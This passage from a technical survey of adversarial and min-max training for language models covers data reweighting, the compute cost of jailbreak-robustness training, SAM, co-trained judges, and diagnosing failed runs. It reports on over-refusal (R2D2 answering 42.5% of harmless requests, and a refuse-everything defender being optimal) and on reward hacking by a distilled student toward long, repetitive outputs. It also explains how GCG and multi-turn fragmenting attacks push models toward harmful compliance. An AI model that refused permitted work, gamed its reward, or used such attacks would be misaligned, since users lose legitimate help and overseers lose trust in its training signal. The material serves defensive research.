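The weight stayed high because the update takes many steps to reverse a large increase. Chen and colleagues used a step size of 0.03 and divided each domain's loss by its value early in training. For the code weight to rise from 0.30 to 0.56, the code loss must exceed the other losses by a total of about 36, summed over steps. To reverse the change, it must then fall below them by the same total. Losses can't be negative, so if the other domains' losses are down to 0.3 of their initial level, the gap is at most 0.3 per step and the reversal takes at least 120 steps,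 which is most of a 150-step run.

The domains were also hard to compare because different teachers give losses on different scales. When the researchers used the raw losses, the adversary eventually put all the weight on code. Dividing by the initial loss helps but can still hide a decline. Suppose the loss for following instructions falls from 1 to 0.2 and then doubles to 0.4, while the loss for code stays at 0.8. Group DRO gives more weight to code, even though the student is getting worse at following instructions.

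### Repairs for noisy weights

Chen and colleagues designed a method called RDS-MOPD with a separate repair for each of the three problems.

To reduce the effect of spikes, the method limits each new reading to between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median of the previous five. In the three-group example, a reading of 30 would become 1.65, and the group's share would rise only from 33 to about 35 percent. If the loss has really changed, the median reaches the new level after three steps, and readings at that level are no longer altered. The method also recalculates the weights at each update instead of multiplying the previous ones, so old readings lose their influence.

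They tested the limit by feeding the scheduler a recorded run with an artificial loss spike of 64 times the normal value. With the limit, the spike moved the domain shares by at most 3.3 percentage points right away and 0.2 points after 40 steps. Without it, the changes were 17.2 and 2.7 points. Most of the shift disappeared even without the limit, probably because the scheduler recalculated the weights each time.

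An earlier method also limits the influence of extreme losses. In small-scale work from 2021, Zhai and colleagues proposed DORO, a form of DRO that discards a fraction of the examples with the highest losses, because outliers tend to dominate the worst case. If 19 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 30, their average is 2.45, but it drops to 1 without the extreme example. However, rare, difficult examples can look like outliers. The smallest MultiNLI group makes up less than 1 percent of the data, so discarding the worst 1 percent could remove the group that needs protection. RDS-MOPD limits extreme readings instead of discarding them, so they keep some influence.

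RDS-MOPD estimates the noise and reacts less to small differences between domains when the evidence is weak. It first calculates a basic mixture that favors domains where the model has a lot left to learn and has made fast recent progress. If no domain's progress score exceeds one standard error, a domain's share of this mixture can change by at most 17.5 percentage points per update. Under the scoring rule of an earlier method, D³-MOPD, a share could change by 47.6 points on the same evidence.

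Finally, the adversary compares each domain's current loss ℓ_d with the lowest level it has reached so far, ℓ_d\*:

$$h_d = \min\left(\log \frac{\ell_d}{\ell_d^*},\; \log 2\right), \qquad q_d \propto p_d\, e^{h_d}$$

Here p_d is the domain's share in the basic mixture, and q_d is its final share, ignoring the minimum share set for each domain. A domain whose loss is at its best level gets no extra weight, and one whose loss has risen 50 percent above that level gets 1.5 times its basic weight before the shares are rescaled to sum to one. The factor never exceeds 2, so the adversary can't control the whole budget.

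In a stress test, the researchers added noise to the code teacher from step 30 on, which multiplied the measured code loss by about 2.5. Over the next 30 steps, the share of code prompts differed from that of an undisturbed run by only 1.1 percentage points on average. The method can therefore withstand a faulty signal for a short time, but the test doesn't show whether it could do so over a long run.

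The table shows the average score on six benchmarks, two for each skill, at each run's best checkpoint.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 30.5 |
| Plain group DRO | 31.9 |
| D³-MOPD (no adversary) | 32.1 |
| RDS-MOPD | 32.9 |
| RDS-MOPD without the adversary | 32.9 |

Plain group DRO did better than the fixed mixture despite its unstable weights, but part of this lead may come from the choice of prompts. Instruction-following prompts made up 52 percent of the fixed mixture but 20 percent of the prompts in the group DRO run, which also used 40 percent math and 40 percent code. The group DRO run applied the adversary's weights to the losses.

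Data weights can also oscillate without an adversary, as they did in D³-MOPD, which favors the domains making the most progress. In 7 of 14 updates, it changed at least one domain's share by more than 30 percentage points. Late in training, math's share alternated between 17.5 and 65.1 percent while the math loss barely changed. Chen and colleagues attribute five of the seven large changes to noise, because those changes usually disappeared when they reran the scheduler on the same losses with the noise reshuffled. RDS-MOPD made no changes of that size.

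The last row of the table suggests that the adversary contributed little to the final scores, though that row comes from a single run and the others average three. The adversary did change the mixture. In a replay of recorded losses, it raised the average share of the domain that had slipped furthest from its best level, from 27.7 to 38.2 percent. But its largest benefit on any benchmark was about half a point, on a math competition, and one of the two instruction-following scores was a point lower with it. Removing the noise estimate or the limit on spikes lowered the average score more, to 32.3 and 32.6 respectively.

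## How much compute does the inner maximization add?

The inner maximization can add almost no compute, or it can make a training step take more than a hundred times as much. The amount depends mainly on how the adversary searches and how much of the data it attacks.

### Counting passes through the network

An ordinary training step consists of a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. If the adversary takes K gradient steps to increase the loss before the model takes one to decrease it, each of the adversary's steps needs its own forward and backward pass. The full training step then takes about K + 1 times as much compute as an ordinary one.

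A common rule of thumb puts the cost of ordinary training at six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore

$$C_K \approx (K+1) \times 6ND$$

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations without an adversary, 1.4 × 10²⁴ with K = 1 and 7.9 × 10²⁴ with K = 10. To use K = 10 with the same compute as training without an adversary, a developer would have to cut the training data from 15 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion.

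The same multiplier matters much less in fine-tuning. Training this model on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and K = 10 raises that to 5.3 × 10¹⁸, which is still less than a hundred-thousandth of the operations needed for pretraining.

The factor K + 1 is often an overestimate. If the adversary attacks only a share s of the examples, the factor drops to about 1 + sK, so ten uphill steps on an eighth of the data multiply training compute by 2.25 instead of 11. Attacks on inputs or activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers) also take less compute than attacks on weights. About half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, which these attacks don't need, so each uphill step takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six.

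Group reweighting needs no extra passes through the model for the inner maximization. The forward pass already produces the group losses, and the exponentiated-gradient update takes only a few more operations per group, so group DRO added less than 5 percent to running time in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Using excess losses takes more compute because it requires a reference model. In *DoReMi*, the reference model and the proxy each had 280 million parameters, so training both on the same number of tokens as an 8-billion-parameter model would add about 7 percent to the larger model's training compute.

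### Searching over text

The adversaries that use the most compute search for text. In this training, the model learns to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker adds a suffix designed to make it comply. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and the adversary can't move between them in small continuous steps. A standard search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to suggest replacements for single tokens. It then runs the model on hundreds of candidate suffixes and keeps the best one.

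*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much compute this search takes in R2D2, an earlier method that trains models against GCG suffixes. R2D2 takes five search steps per attacked example, and each step needs 513 forward passes and one backward pass.

Their two methods perturb the embeddings instead, where ten ordinary gradient steps are enough. CAT mixes attacked harmful requests with normal chat data. CAPO is an adversarial version of IPO, the preference-training loss described earlier, and uses only harmful requests. The last row of the table follows from their formulas for the number of passes.

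| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of examples attacked | one-eighth | one-eighth | all |
| Passes in the whole run | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update (7-billion-parameter model) | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Cost of an update relative to the same update without attacks | 144 | 2.1 | 6 |

CAT and CAPO both use K = 10, but neither comes close to the factor of 11. One reason is that CAT attacks only a few of its examples. Both methods also compute two losses for each attacked request, one for the safe answer and one for the harmful answer, so the attack makes up a smaller share of the total compute.

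At 1,568 seconds per update, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days on one GPU. In practice, R2D2 saves time by reusing earlier attacks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports running R2D2 in less than 12 hours on eight GPUs.

### Does the cheaper adversary still work?

Xhonneux and colleagues found that robustness to perturbed embeddings often protects a model against attacks in actual text, even though a perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real token. CAPO reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 70 to 17.5 percent. The same fine-tuning without attacks reduced it only to 67.5 percent, so most of the reduction depended on the compute used for the adversary.

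However, CAT protected against some attacks better than others. On the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 87.5 to 17.5 percent, but attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt fell only from 90 to 77.5 percent. Each of these tests used only 40 requests.

The embedding methods also needed some stabilizing. Without limits on the two losses, models tended to stop answering harmless requests. In a DPO-based version, training became unstable if the researchers also applied the attack to the reference model. R2D2's compute-intensive search did not prevent excessive refusal either. Its model answered only 42.5 percent of a set of harmless commands, such as "Tell me a story".

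Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked the embeddings and four layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Compared with plain refusal training, their method took 9 times as many passes over a whole run, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. Their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and general ability.

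The method took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. One likely reason for the smaller reduction in GPU hours is that a GPU can evaluate many candidate suffixes at once, but has to run successive gradient steps one after another.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, adding latent attacks to refusal training lowered the success rate of attacks written by another language model from 14.3 to 3.3 percent. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.9 to 61.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried combining latent attacks with R2D2, but training became unstable and they did not pursue the combination.

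### A smaller model for the attack

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026), He, Lin and colleagues further reduced the compute needed for latent attacks. They used pretrained language models adapted to classify text, for instance to decide whether a film review is positive.

In ordinary latent adversarial training, eight uphill steps account for an estimated two-thirds of the compute. The attack therefore makes each training step use about three times as much compute, well below the factor of nine given by K + 1. The increase is smaller because a latent attack skips the gradients for the weights and can start partway through the network, and because each training step also includes unperturbed text.

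Their method computes the attack on a smaller copy of the model and then applies the resulting perturbation to the full model. They make the copy by removing the 25 percent of feed-forward neurons that seem to matter least for the attack. During adversarial training, they also update only a small added module, with at most 0.02 percent as many parameters as the model. The table shows trillions of operations per training step, with the success rate of GCG attacks in parentheses.

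| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 162 (19%) | 331 (35%) | 3,750 (58%) |
| Latent adversarial training | 29 (14%) | 66 (10%) | 167 (2%) |
| He and colleagues | 20 (33%) | 39 (26%) | 140 (15%) |

The new method uses on average 29.6 percent less compute than latent adversarial training, but the reduction ranges from 16 percent for the largest model to 41 percent for the 3-billion-parameter one. The new method is also less robust at every size. R2D2 uses the most compute and, on the largest model, gives by far the worst protection, although He and colleagues note that more rounds of training might improve it.

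The choice of which neurons to prune strongly affects robustness. On the smallest model, GCG attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time when the researchers computed the training attacks on an unpruned model, and 33 percent when they first removed a quarter of the neurons. The success rate was 95 percent when they chose that quarter at random, and 89 percent when they removed half the neurons. Perturbations computed on a poor copy don't work on the full model, so the full model trains against attacks that are too weak.

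### The risk of a single cheap step

Taking too few steps can also make the adversary weak. Training image classifiers against one-step attacks sometimes fails suddenly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a network trained this way to classify small photographs. Around the 13th pass through the data, its accuracy against one-step attacks shot up while its accuracy against ten-step attacks dropped sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting because the model has overfitted to the weak attack.

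For example, suppose the adversary can choose any perturbation δ between 0 and 1, and the model's loss is 4δ(1 − δ). The loss slopes upward at δ = 0, so a one-step attack jumps to the far end, δ = 1, where the loss is 0. An attack that moves 0.1 at a time finds a loss of 1 at δ = 0.5. Training against the one-step attack never penalizes this peak.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that larger steps strengthen a low-compute attack, but if the steps are too large, accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero. Examples with large gradients are the most likely to cause this failure, and adapting the step size to each example prevented it in the paper's experiments.

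Another remedy, proposed in *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022), is to add strong random noise to the image before the single step. This matched or beat the best earlier method with a third of the compute, and the paper reported no catastrophic overfitting. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) later noted that even this method fails when the permitted perturbations are large enough.

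It is unclear whether catastrophic overfitting also occurs in large language models. In a preliminary test, Xhonneux and colleagues reduced CAPO's attack on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from ten steps to one. The one-step version lowered the success rate of GCG attacks by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points for the ten-step version, but it reduced general abilities slightly more.

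That result shows no sign of the problem, but it comes from a single small model tested only with text attacks. A multi-step attack on the embeddings would be a more direct test, because it searches the same space as the one-step attack used in training. If one step proves reliable, a CAPO update would take 1.5 times the compute of an update without attacks, instead of 6 times.

### SAM doubles the cost of each step

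SAM computes two gradients per step, and because it perturbs the model's weights, each gradient requires a full forward and backward pass. A SAM step therefore takes almost exactly twice as much compute as an ordinary one.

For language modeling, this extra compute did not initially improve results. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. At every size up to 118 million parameters, SAM had a slightly higher loss on new text than AdamW, a common variant of Adam, after the same number of steps.

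At 1.2 billion parameters, the SAM runs broke down numerically and gave no valid loss. In the shorter of two training setups, gradually increasing the perturbation size at the start fixed this problem, but the resulting loss of 3.08 was no better than AdamW's.

SAM's poor results have been traced to how it flattens the loss. Suppose a model gives one of two possible next words the probability p. The curvature of the loss with respect to the model's raw score is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A model can therefore reduce the curvature just by becoming more confident, whether or not it is right.

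In image models, changes that made the network's function itself smoother roughly balanced the confidence effect, but in language models the confidence effect dominated. In a 24-million-parameter language model, SAM cut the largest curvature of the loss from 10.6 to 2.7, the lowest of any method tested, but it also had the worst loss on new text.

Their repair, Functional-SAM, splits the gradient into two factors, namely how the network's outputs F respond to the weights and how the loss responds to those outputs. SAM computes both factors at the perturbed weights, while Functional-SAM perturbs only the first:

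$$g = \nabla_\theta F(\theta + \epsilon) \cdot \nabla_F L(\theta)$$

The best version also rescales the perturbation using Adam's running estimates of gradient size. At 1.2 billion parameters, it trained without numerical problems and reached a loss of 3.05, against 3.08 for AdamW. In the longer setup, it reached 2.61, against 2.63 for AdamW.

These comparisons use equal numbers of steps, so Functional-SAM used twice as much compute as AdamW. AdamW's loss fell from 3.08 with about 1.3 billion tokens to 2.63 with about 24 billion, or roughly 0.1 per doubling of the data on average. Although later doublings help less, using the extra compute to train on more data would probably have lowered the loss by more than Functional-SAM did. Functional-SAM makes more sense when new data are scarce.

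### Flatter models forget less

SAM may be more useful for what happens after pretraining. Fine-tuning a model on a new subject usually makes it worse at what it learned before. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, the loss on the original data rises by approximately

$$\tfrac12\, d^2 \kappa$$

where κ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of the move. Halving the curvature therefore halves the forgetting for a move of the same length.

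In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models with 20 to 150 million parameters. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with either SAM or AdamW, then fine-tuned them on code. For the same performance on code, loss on the original data rose by about 0.1 with SAM and about 0.5 with AdamW. The SAM models forgot less even though their loss before fine-tuning was similar or worse.

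Much of SAM's benefit remained when it was used only while the learning rate decreased at the end of pretraining. This added about 10 percent to the total compute, compared with about 100 percent for using SAM for the whole run.

Watts and colleagues then applied SAM to OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued its training for 50 billion tokens with either SAM or AdamW. SAM's extra passes used about 1.2 percent as much compute as all the earlier training. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored 42.9 on a set of general benchmarks and the AdamW model 43.2. After fine-tuning on three datasets of math problems or instructions, the SAM model had lost 22 to 35 percent less of its benchmark performance than the AdamW model. It also lost 40 percent less when the researchers compressed its weights to 4 bits each. SAM did not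 reduce forgetting on a fourth dataset, about music.

Like SAM, a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final decrease in the learning rate can make a model flatter, but without the extra compute of an inner maximization. Both changes reduced forgetting in experiments with 60-million-parameter models. The OLMo experiment compared SAM only with the standard recipe, so it doesn't show whether SAM improves on these changes enough to justify its extra compute.

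### Cheaper versions of SAM

SAM also needs extra memory, which can be a bigger obstacle than time in fine-tuning. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that full SAM nearly doubled the time per step for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It also had to store a perturbation as large as the model, and in their setup it ran out of GPU memory even with one example per batch.

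Their alternative perturbs only the output layer, which contains less than 5 percent of the model's parameters. Calculating this perturbation doesn't require a second full pass, so it adds only 2 to 3 percent to training time. With this change, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO rose from 19.0 to 23.1 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests.

When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer, it can accidentally lower the probability of the preferred one too. Luo and colleagues show in a simplified model that SAM weakens this side effect, and they saw the same pattern in language models. This problem differs from the one in pretraining, where Singh and colleagues blamed SAM's failure on its effect on the raw output scores, so perturbing the output layer for DPO is less surprising than it seems.

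In *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead perturb and update only some of the layers at each step, favoring those with large gradients. When they fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each backward pass computed gradients for only 21 percent of the weights on average. But training time fell by only 20.5 percent compared with full SAM. The method still needs two complete forward passes, and the backward pass has to go through frozen layers to reach active ones below them.

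The version of SAM that uses less compute averaged 59.4 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.3 for full SAM and 59.0 for AdamW. These differences are small, so the results support using it in place of full SAM but give little reason to prefer either to ordinary fine-tuning.

### The cost of a judge

The extra compute for a co-trained judge depends on the judge's size and on how much it reads and writes. In Bou and colleagues' largest experiment, the judge had 235 billion parameters and the generator 32 billion. The judge's share of the compute was probably much smaller than its share of the parameters, because it reads only the final answers, not the reasoning, and its verdict is a single token. The Qwen3 model of that size also uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

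For a rough estimate, suppose each response contains 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. For every token, the generator needs about two operations per parameter to write it, six to train on it and two to compute the KL penalty. The judge needs two operations per parameter to score each token of the answer. It then needs six to train on each token of that answer and of a reference answer, which we can assume has the same length. Ignoring the prompts, the totals per response are

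$$10 \times 32 \times 10^9 \times 2500 = 8.0 \times 10^{14}$$

for the generator and

$$14 \times 22 \times 10^9 \times 500 = 1.5 \times 10^{14}$$

for the judge, which therefore adds about 19 percent. If the judge used all 235 billion parameters for every token, it would add about 206 percent. Skipping judge updates when its accuracy is too high reduces the cost further.

The hardware must, however, hold every parameter in memory. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the judge's weights takes 470 gigabytes. The averaged judge needs a second copy, but Bou and colleagues point out that some training systems keep separate copies for training and scoring anyway.

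Training also took longer with a judge than with an exact checker in Bou and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle experiments, because the judge had to learn the reward during the run. A 1.7-billion-parameter generator with a 32-billion-parameter judge did better than the checker-trained version after 4,000 steps. The judge was about 19 times the size of the generator, so it could easily have used more compute.

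In RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, one model serves as both policy and critic, which saves memory but requires generating more text. The critic reasons before each verdict, and it produces one set of verdicts to reward the policy and another for its own training. If the two sets are equally large, the model generates two verdicts in addition to each policy answer, while training with an exact checker requires only the answer. Shortening the verdicts isn't an easy way to save compute, because the critic stopped giving useful feedback when it didn't reason first.

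On DeepMath, RARO also improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model only about half as much as training with an exact checker did. For this task and model size, training with a reliable checker, when one exists, therefore uses less compute and works better.

For tasks without a checker, a fairer comparison is with a frozen judge, which also has to score every answer. Compared with a frozen judge, the min-max objective adds only the compute used to train the judge. In the estimate for the 235-billion-parameter judge, training uses six-sevenths of the judge's compute, or about 16 of the 19 percent.

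## Is the min-max structure the cause of the failures seen in language models?

Language model training can fail without an adversary. A failed adversarial run is therefore evidence that the min-max structure causes failures only if the same run would have succeeded without it, and few experiments have checked this.

### Failures without an adversary

In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) pretrained four language models in the ordinary way, and all four runs failed. The loss fell smoothly at first, then jumped as the gradients exploded. The jump came after about 30,000 steps in the model with 5 million parameters, 50,000 in the one with 40 million, 2,000 in the one with 1 billion and 3,000 in the one with 3 billion.

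Two changes came before the explosions. One was a fall in the stable rank of the weight matrices, which measures how evenly a matrix W spreads its effect over different directions:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}$$

The singular values s_i are the factors by which W stretches its input in each direction, and s₁ is the largest. Four singular values of 1 give a stable rank of 4, while a single value of 2 gives a stable rank of 1. Both matrices have the same overall size, but the second stretches some inputs twice as much.

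The strongest directions of neighboring layers also lined up, so their stretching multiplied instead of partly canceling. If each of L layers stretches by at least M and the alignment between neighbors is at least a, the whole network stretches some inputs by at least (aM)^L/a. With 24 layers and a fixed alignment, raising aM from 1 to 1.2 multiplies this bound by about 80.

The proposed remedy, the MSign optimizer, makes the nonzero singular values of the chosen matrices equal every 100 steps, while keeping each matrix's overall size. With it, all four models trained stably and at most 7 percent more slowly. In the two smaller models, applying it only to the attention layers was enough to stabilize training, but applying it only to the feed-forward layers was not.

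Reinforcement learning can collapse for a different reason. GRPO often makes several updates on each batch of responses and uses clipping to limit them. Once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the response was sampled, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. If GRPO makes only one update per batch, the probabilities haven't moved yet, so clipping has no effect.

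Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, using a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with an exact checker. Training was stable with two updates per batch, but with one update the reward rose and then collapsed, and the model drifted far from its starting point. A KL penalty of 0.001 did not prevent this, and the reward fell to zero around step 900.

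They blame responses that the model already considers very likely. Changing an outcome's probability p by a small amount δ changes the whole distribution by a KL divergence of at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

For the same δ, this is 25 times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. When the researchers discarded responses with an average token probability above about 0.86, training stayed stable even with one update per batch. When they discarded the same share of responses at random, training collapsed within 100 steps.

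Many adversarial runs use GRPO, and Chi and colleagues set their KL penalty to the same 0.001. A run with a co-trained judge could therefore collapse in this way, and researchers could easily mistake the judge for the cause.

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a fixed teacher scores every token. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The loss converged as smoothly as in a successful run with other models, but the share of responses that reached the length limit rose from 4.1 to 99.4 percent, and the share with severe repetition rose from 4.2 to 38 percent.

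The teacher almost never generated such text, but even before the student was trained, the teacher gave its highest scores to the student's longest and most repetitive responses. Cui and colleagues therefore call the collapse reward hacking. When they excluded from training the responses that hit the length limit, the student recovered, and its average accuracy on four math competitions rose from 10.2 to 13.2 percent. Fine-tuning the student on worked solutions beforehand avoided the problem and gave an average accuracy of 16.4 percent.

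### Rival explanations for a failed adversarial run

All of these faults can also occur in a run with an adversary. The table shows what the main explanations predict.

| Cause | Typical sign | With a frozen adversary | With larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation between the players | regular swings that depend on both step sizes | stops | continues |
| Noisy policy gradients | irregular swings | continues | shrinks |
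| Reward that shifts over time | old answers get new scores | stops | usually continues |
| Numerical or architectural fault | exploding gradients | usually continues | usually continues |
| Wrong target | smooth curves, poor outputs | continues or worsens | continues |

Rotation and a shifting reward are easy to confuse because a learning adversary always changes the reward. In rotation, the adversary changes the reward in response to what the model has just done, and the model then responds to that change. The reward can also shift because the adversary drifts during noisy training, regardless of what the model does.

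*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) shows how a moving target can push a model's update in the wrong direction, even with exact gradients and small steps. Suppose a Solver correctly answers half of all questions at difficulty 5.0, and a Questioner, which is rewarded most for questions the Solver gets right half the time, writes them at 5.1. The Questioner's update makes its questions slightly easier. If the Solver meanwhile improves so that it answers half correctly at 5.3, the questions needed to become harder instead.

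One study looked for oscillation by rerunning R-Zero and testing the questions from each saved Questioner on every saved Solver. In a stable run, later Questioners should write harder questions. Instead, the fourth Questioner's questions were easier than the third's for all the Solvers, and the fifth's were harder again. This is better evidence of oscillation than a reward curve, because every set of questions was tested on the same Solvers. But it covers only a few rounds, so chance differences between rounds could produce a similar pattern.

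DARC instead trains the Questioner against a fixed Solver, and it raised average scores by 10.9 points over the starting models. It also bases the questions on documents and lets the model that supplies the answers read those documents, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the Solver. The R-Quest results also showed that invalid problems contributed to R-Zero's decline.

Some failures come from the way researchers write the objective. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, analyze a zero-sum game in which one model's answer counts for both players. The answer earns r in one role and −r in the other. If both rewards enter the same GRPO group, the mean is zero, and the two updates are

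$$\frac{r}{\sigma}\,\nabla \log \pi(y) \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{r}{\sigma}\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and π(y) the probability of the answer. They cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing about the game. From the outside, such a run would look like a game that had stalled.

Another example is SPIN, a self-play method that trains a model to favor annotated answers over its own earlier ones. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) attributes SPIN's unstable training to the structure of its objective, which optimizes the reward gap between the two kinds of answers. The paper also describes a separate problem: a higher reward doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the previous version of the model. If an annotated answer goes from a probability of 1 to 2 percent and a generated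 one from 10 to 15 percent, the annotated answer gets the higher reward but remains much less likely.

The saddle point itself can also be a bad solution. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study attackers that split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts over several turns. They prove that if the game rewards only safety, a defender that refuses everything is optimal. A run that ends with such a defender has failed, even though training may have converged perfectly. A separate requirement to answer harmless requests would help, but smoother optimization would not.

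### Comparisons that could separate the causes

The most direct test is to repeat a run with the adversary frozen and everything else unchanged. In language models, freezing the adversary often makes the failures worse, as with the frozen judges described earlier and the fixed defender of Liu and colleagues. In those cases, training the opponent was preventing a failure.

Freezing the adversary removes rotation but makes reward hacking easier, so the new run may fail for a new reason. Researchers therefore need to compare how the two runs fail, not just check whether the new run still fails. The result was clearer for the arithmetic puzzle in the RARO experiments, because accuracy declined in the same way with an exact checker.

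For data reweighting, the equivalent test is to train with the weights fixed at their average from the adversarial run. *DoReMi* comes close to this test. Its larger proxy models did worse than ordinary models, while models trained on the fixed average mixtures did better. But the two groups also differed in whether the weights applied to the loss or to the sampling of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights during training.

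SAM's adversary, by contrast, starts afresh on every batch, so it can't cycle with the model from step to step. SAM's numerical breakdown at 1.2 billion parameters, a size at which AdamW succeeded, therefore involved the inner maximization but not cycling.

Changing the ratio of the step sizes could help to distinguish rotation from a reward that drifts by itself. In the product game, with step sizes α for the model and β for the adversary, the joint update has the eigenvalues

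$$\mu = 1 \pm i\sqrt{\alpha\beta}$$

and one turn takes about 2π/√(αβ) steps. With both step sizes at 0.1, that is 63 steps. Cutting the adversary's step size to a quarter doubles this to 126. If the reward were only drifting at the judge's own pace, the same cut would slow the swings about fourfold. If the swings came from noisy policy gradients, they would have no regular period to begin with. Real runs use Adam and have some damping, so these factors are only a rough guide.

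The BigGAN restarts described earlier were a test of this kind. In the product game, reducing either player's step size slows the outward spiral by the same amount. In BigGAN, a lower learning rate helped only when Brock and colleagues applied it to the generator. This asymmetry doesn't fit simple rotation and is better explained by a discriminator that can no longer keep up with the generator.

### Measuring rotation directly

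Researchers can also look for rotation in the gradients themselves. Let v(θ, φ) contain the gradients of both players' losses, with θ for the model's parameters and φ for the adversary's. Its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, has four blocks:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla^2_{\theta} L_\theta & \nabla_\varphi \nabla_\theta L_\theta \\ \nabla_\theta \nabla_\varphi L_\varphi & \nabla^2_{\varphi} L_\varphi \end{pmatrix}$$

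The diagonal blocks describe the curvature of each player's own loss, and the off-diagonal blocks describe how each player's gradient changes when the opponent moves. In ordinary minimization, the corresponding matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and very small steps can't circle a solution. In a game, the eigenvalues can have imaginary parts, which produce rotation. For the product game they are ±i, and adding penalties of strength m makes them m ± i.

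Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, estimated the largest of these eigenvalues for GANs trained on artificial data, handwritten digits and small photographs. They also used a simpler measure, the path-angle, which is the angle between the joint gradient and a straight line from the networks' initial parameters to their best ones, computed at many points along the line. The cosine of this angle switches sign at the end point if that point only attracts, and rotation adds a bump to the cosine's curve.

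They found the bump in every GAN they tested, along with large imaginary eigenvalues, yet these GANs worked well. Most had reached a stable point that was not a Nash equilibrium, because the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss rather than a minimum. Training can therefore succeed despite strong rotation, so finding rotation in a failed run would not prove that it caused the failure.

The eigenvalues would be more informative if they also predicted the timing of the swings. *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (2026) analyzes the eigenvalues of the complete update, including the step size. Their distance from zero shows whether deviations grow or shrink, and their angle gives the frequency of the oscillation. An angle of 0.1 radians means one full oscillation about every 63 steps. If the reward in an adversarial run swung with the predicted period, and the period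 changed as expected with the step sizes, rotation would be a convincing explanation for the swings.

Researchers still make such measurements for GANs. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025), for example, estimates the Jacobian's eigenvalues after reducing the number of dimensions. No comparable measurement seems to exist for a language model trained against an adversary. La Malfa and colleagues come closest by comparing the directions of the attacker's and defender's gradients. But rotation depends on how each gradient changes when the other player moves, which the angle between the two gradients doesn't show.

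The path-angle would be practical at this scale because it needs only gradients. The main difficulty is that noise in policy gradients from sampled text could hide the bump unless the batches were very large. Training only small add-on modules, as La Malfa and colleagues did, would also make the eigenvalues easier to estimate, because it involves far fewer parameters.

### Does the risk grow with model size?

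Ren and colleagues saw the same kind of pretraining failure at all four model sizes, but their experiment does not show that larger size makes it come sooner. The two small models failed after roughly 3.5 billion tokens and the two large ones after only 130 to 200 million. However, the large models also had higher learning rates and different numbers of layers, and the smallest model trained on different text.

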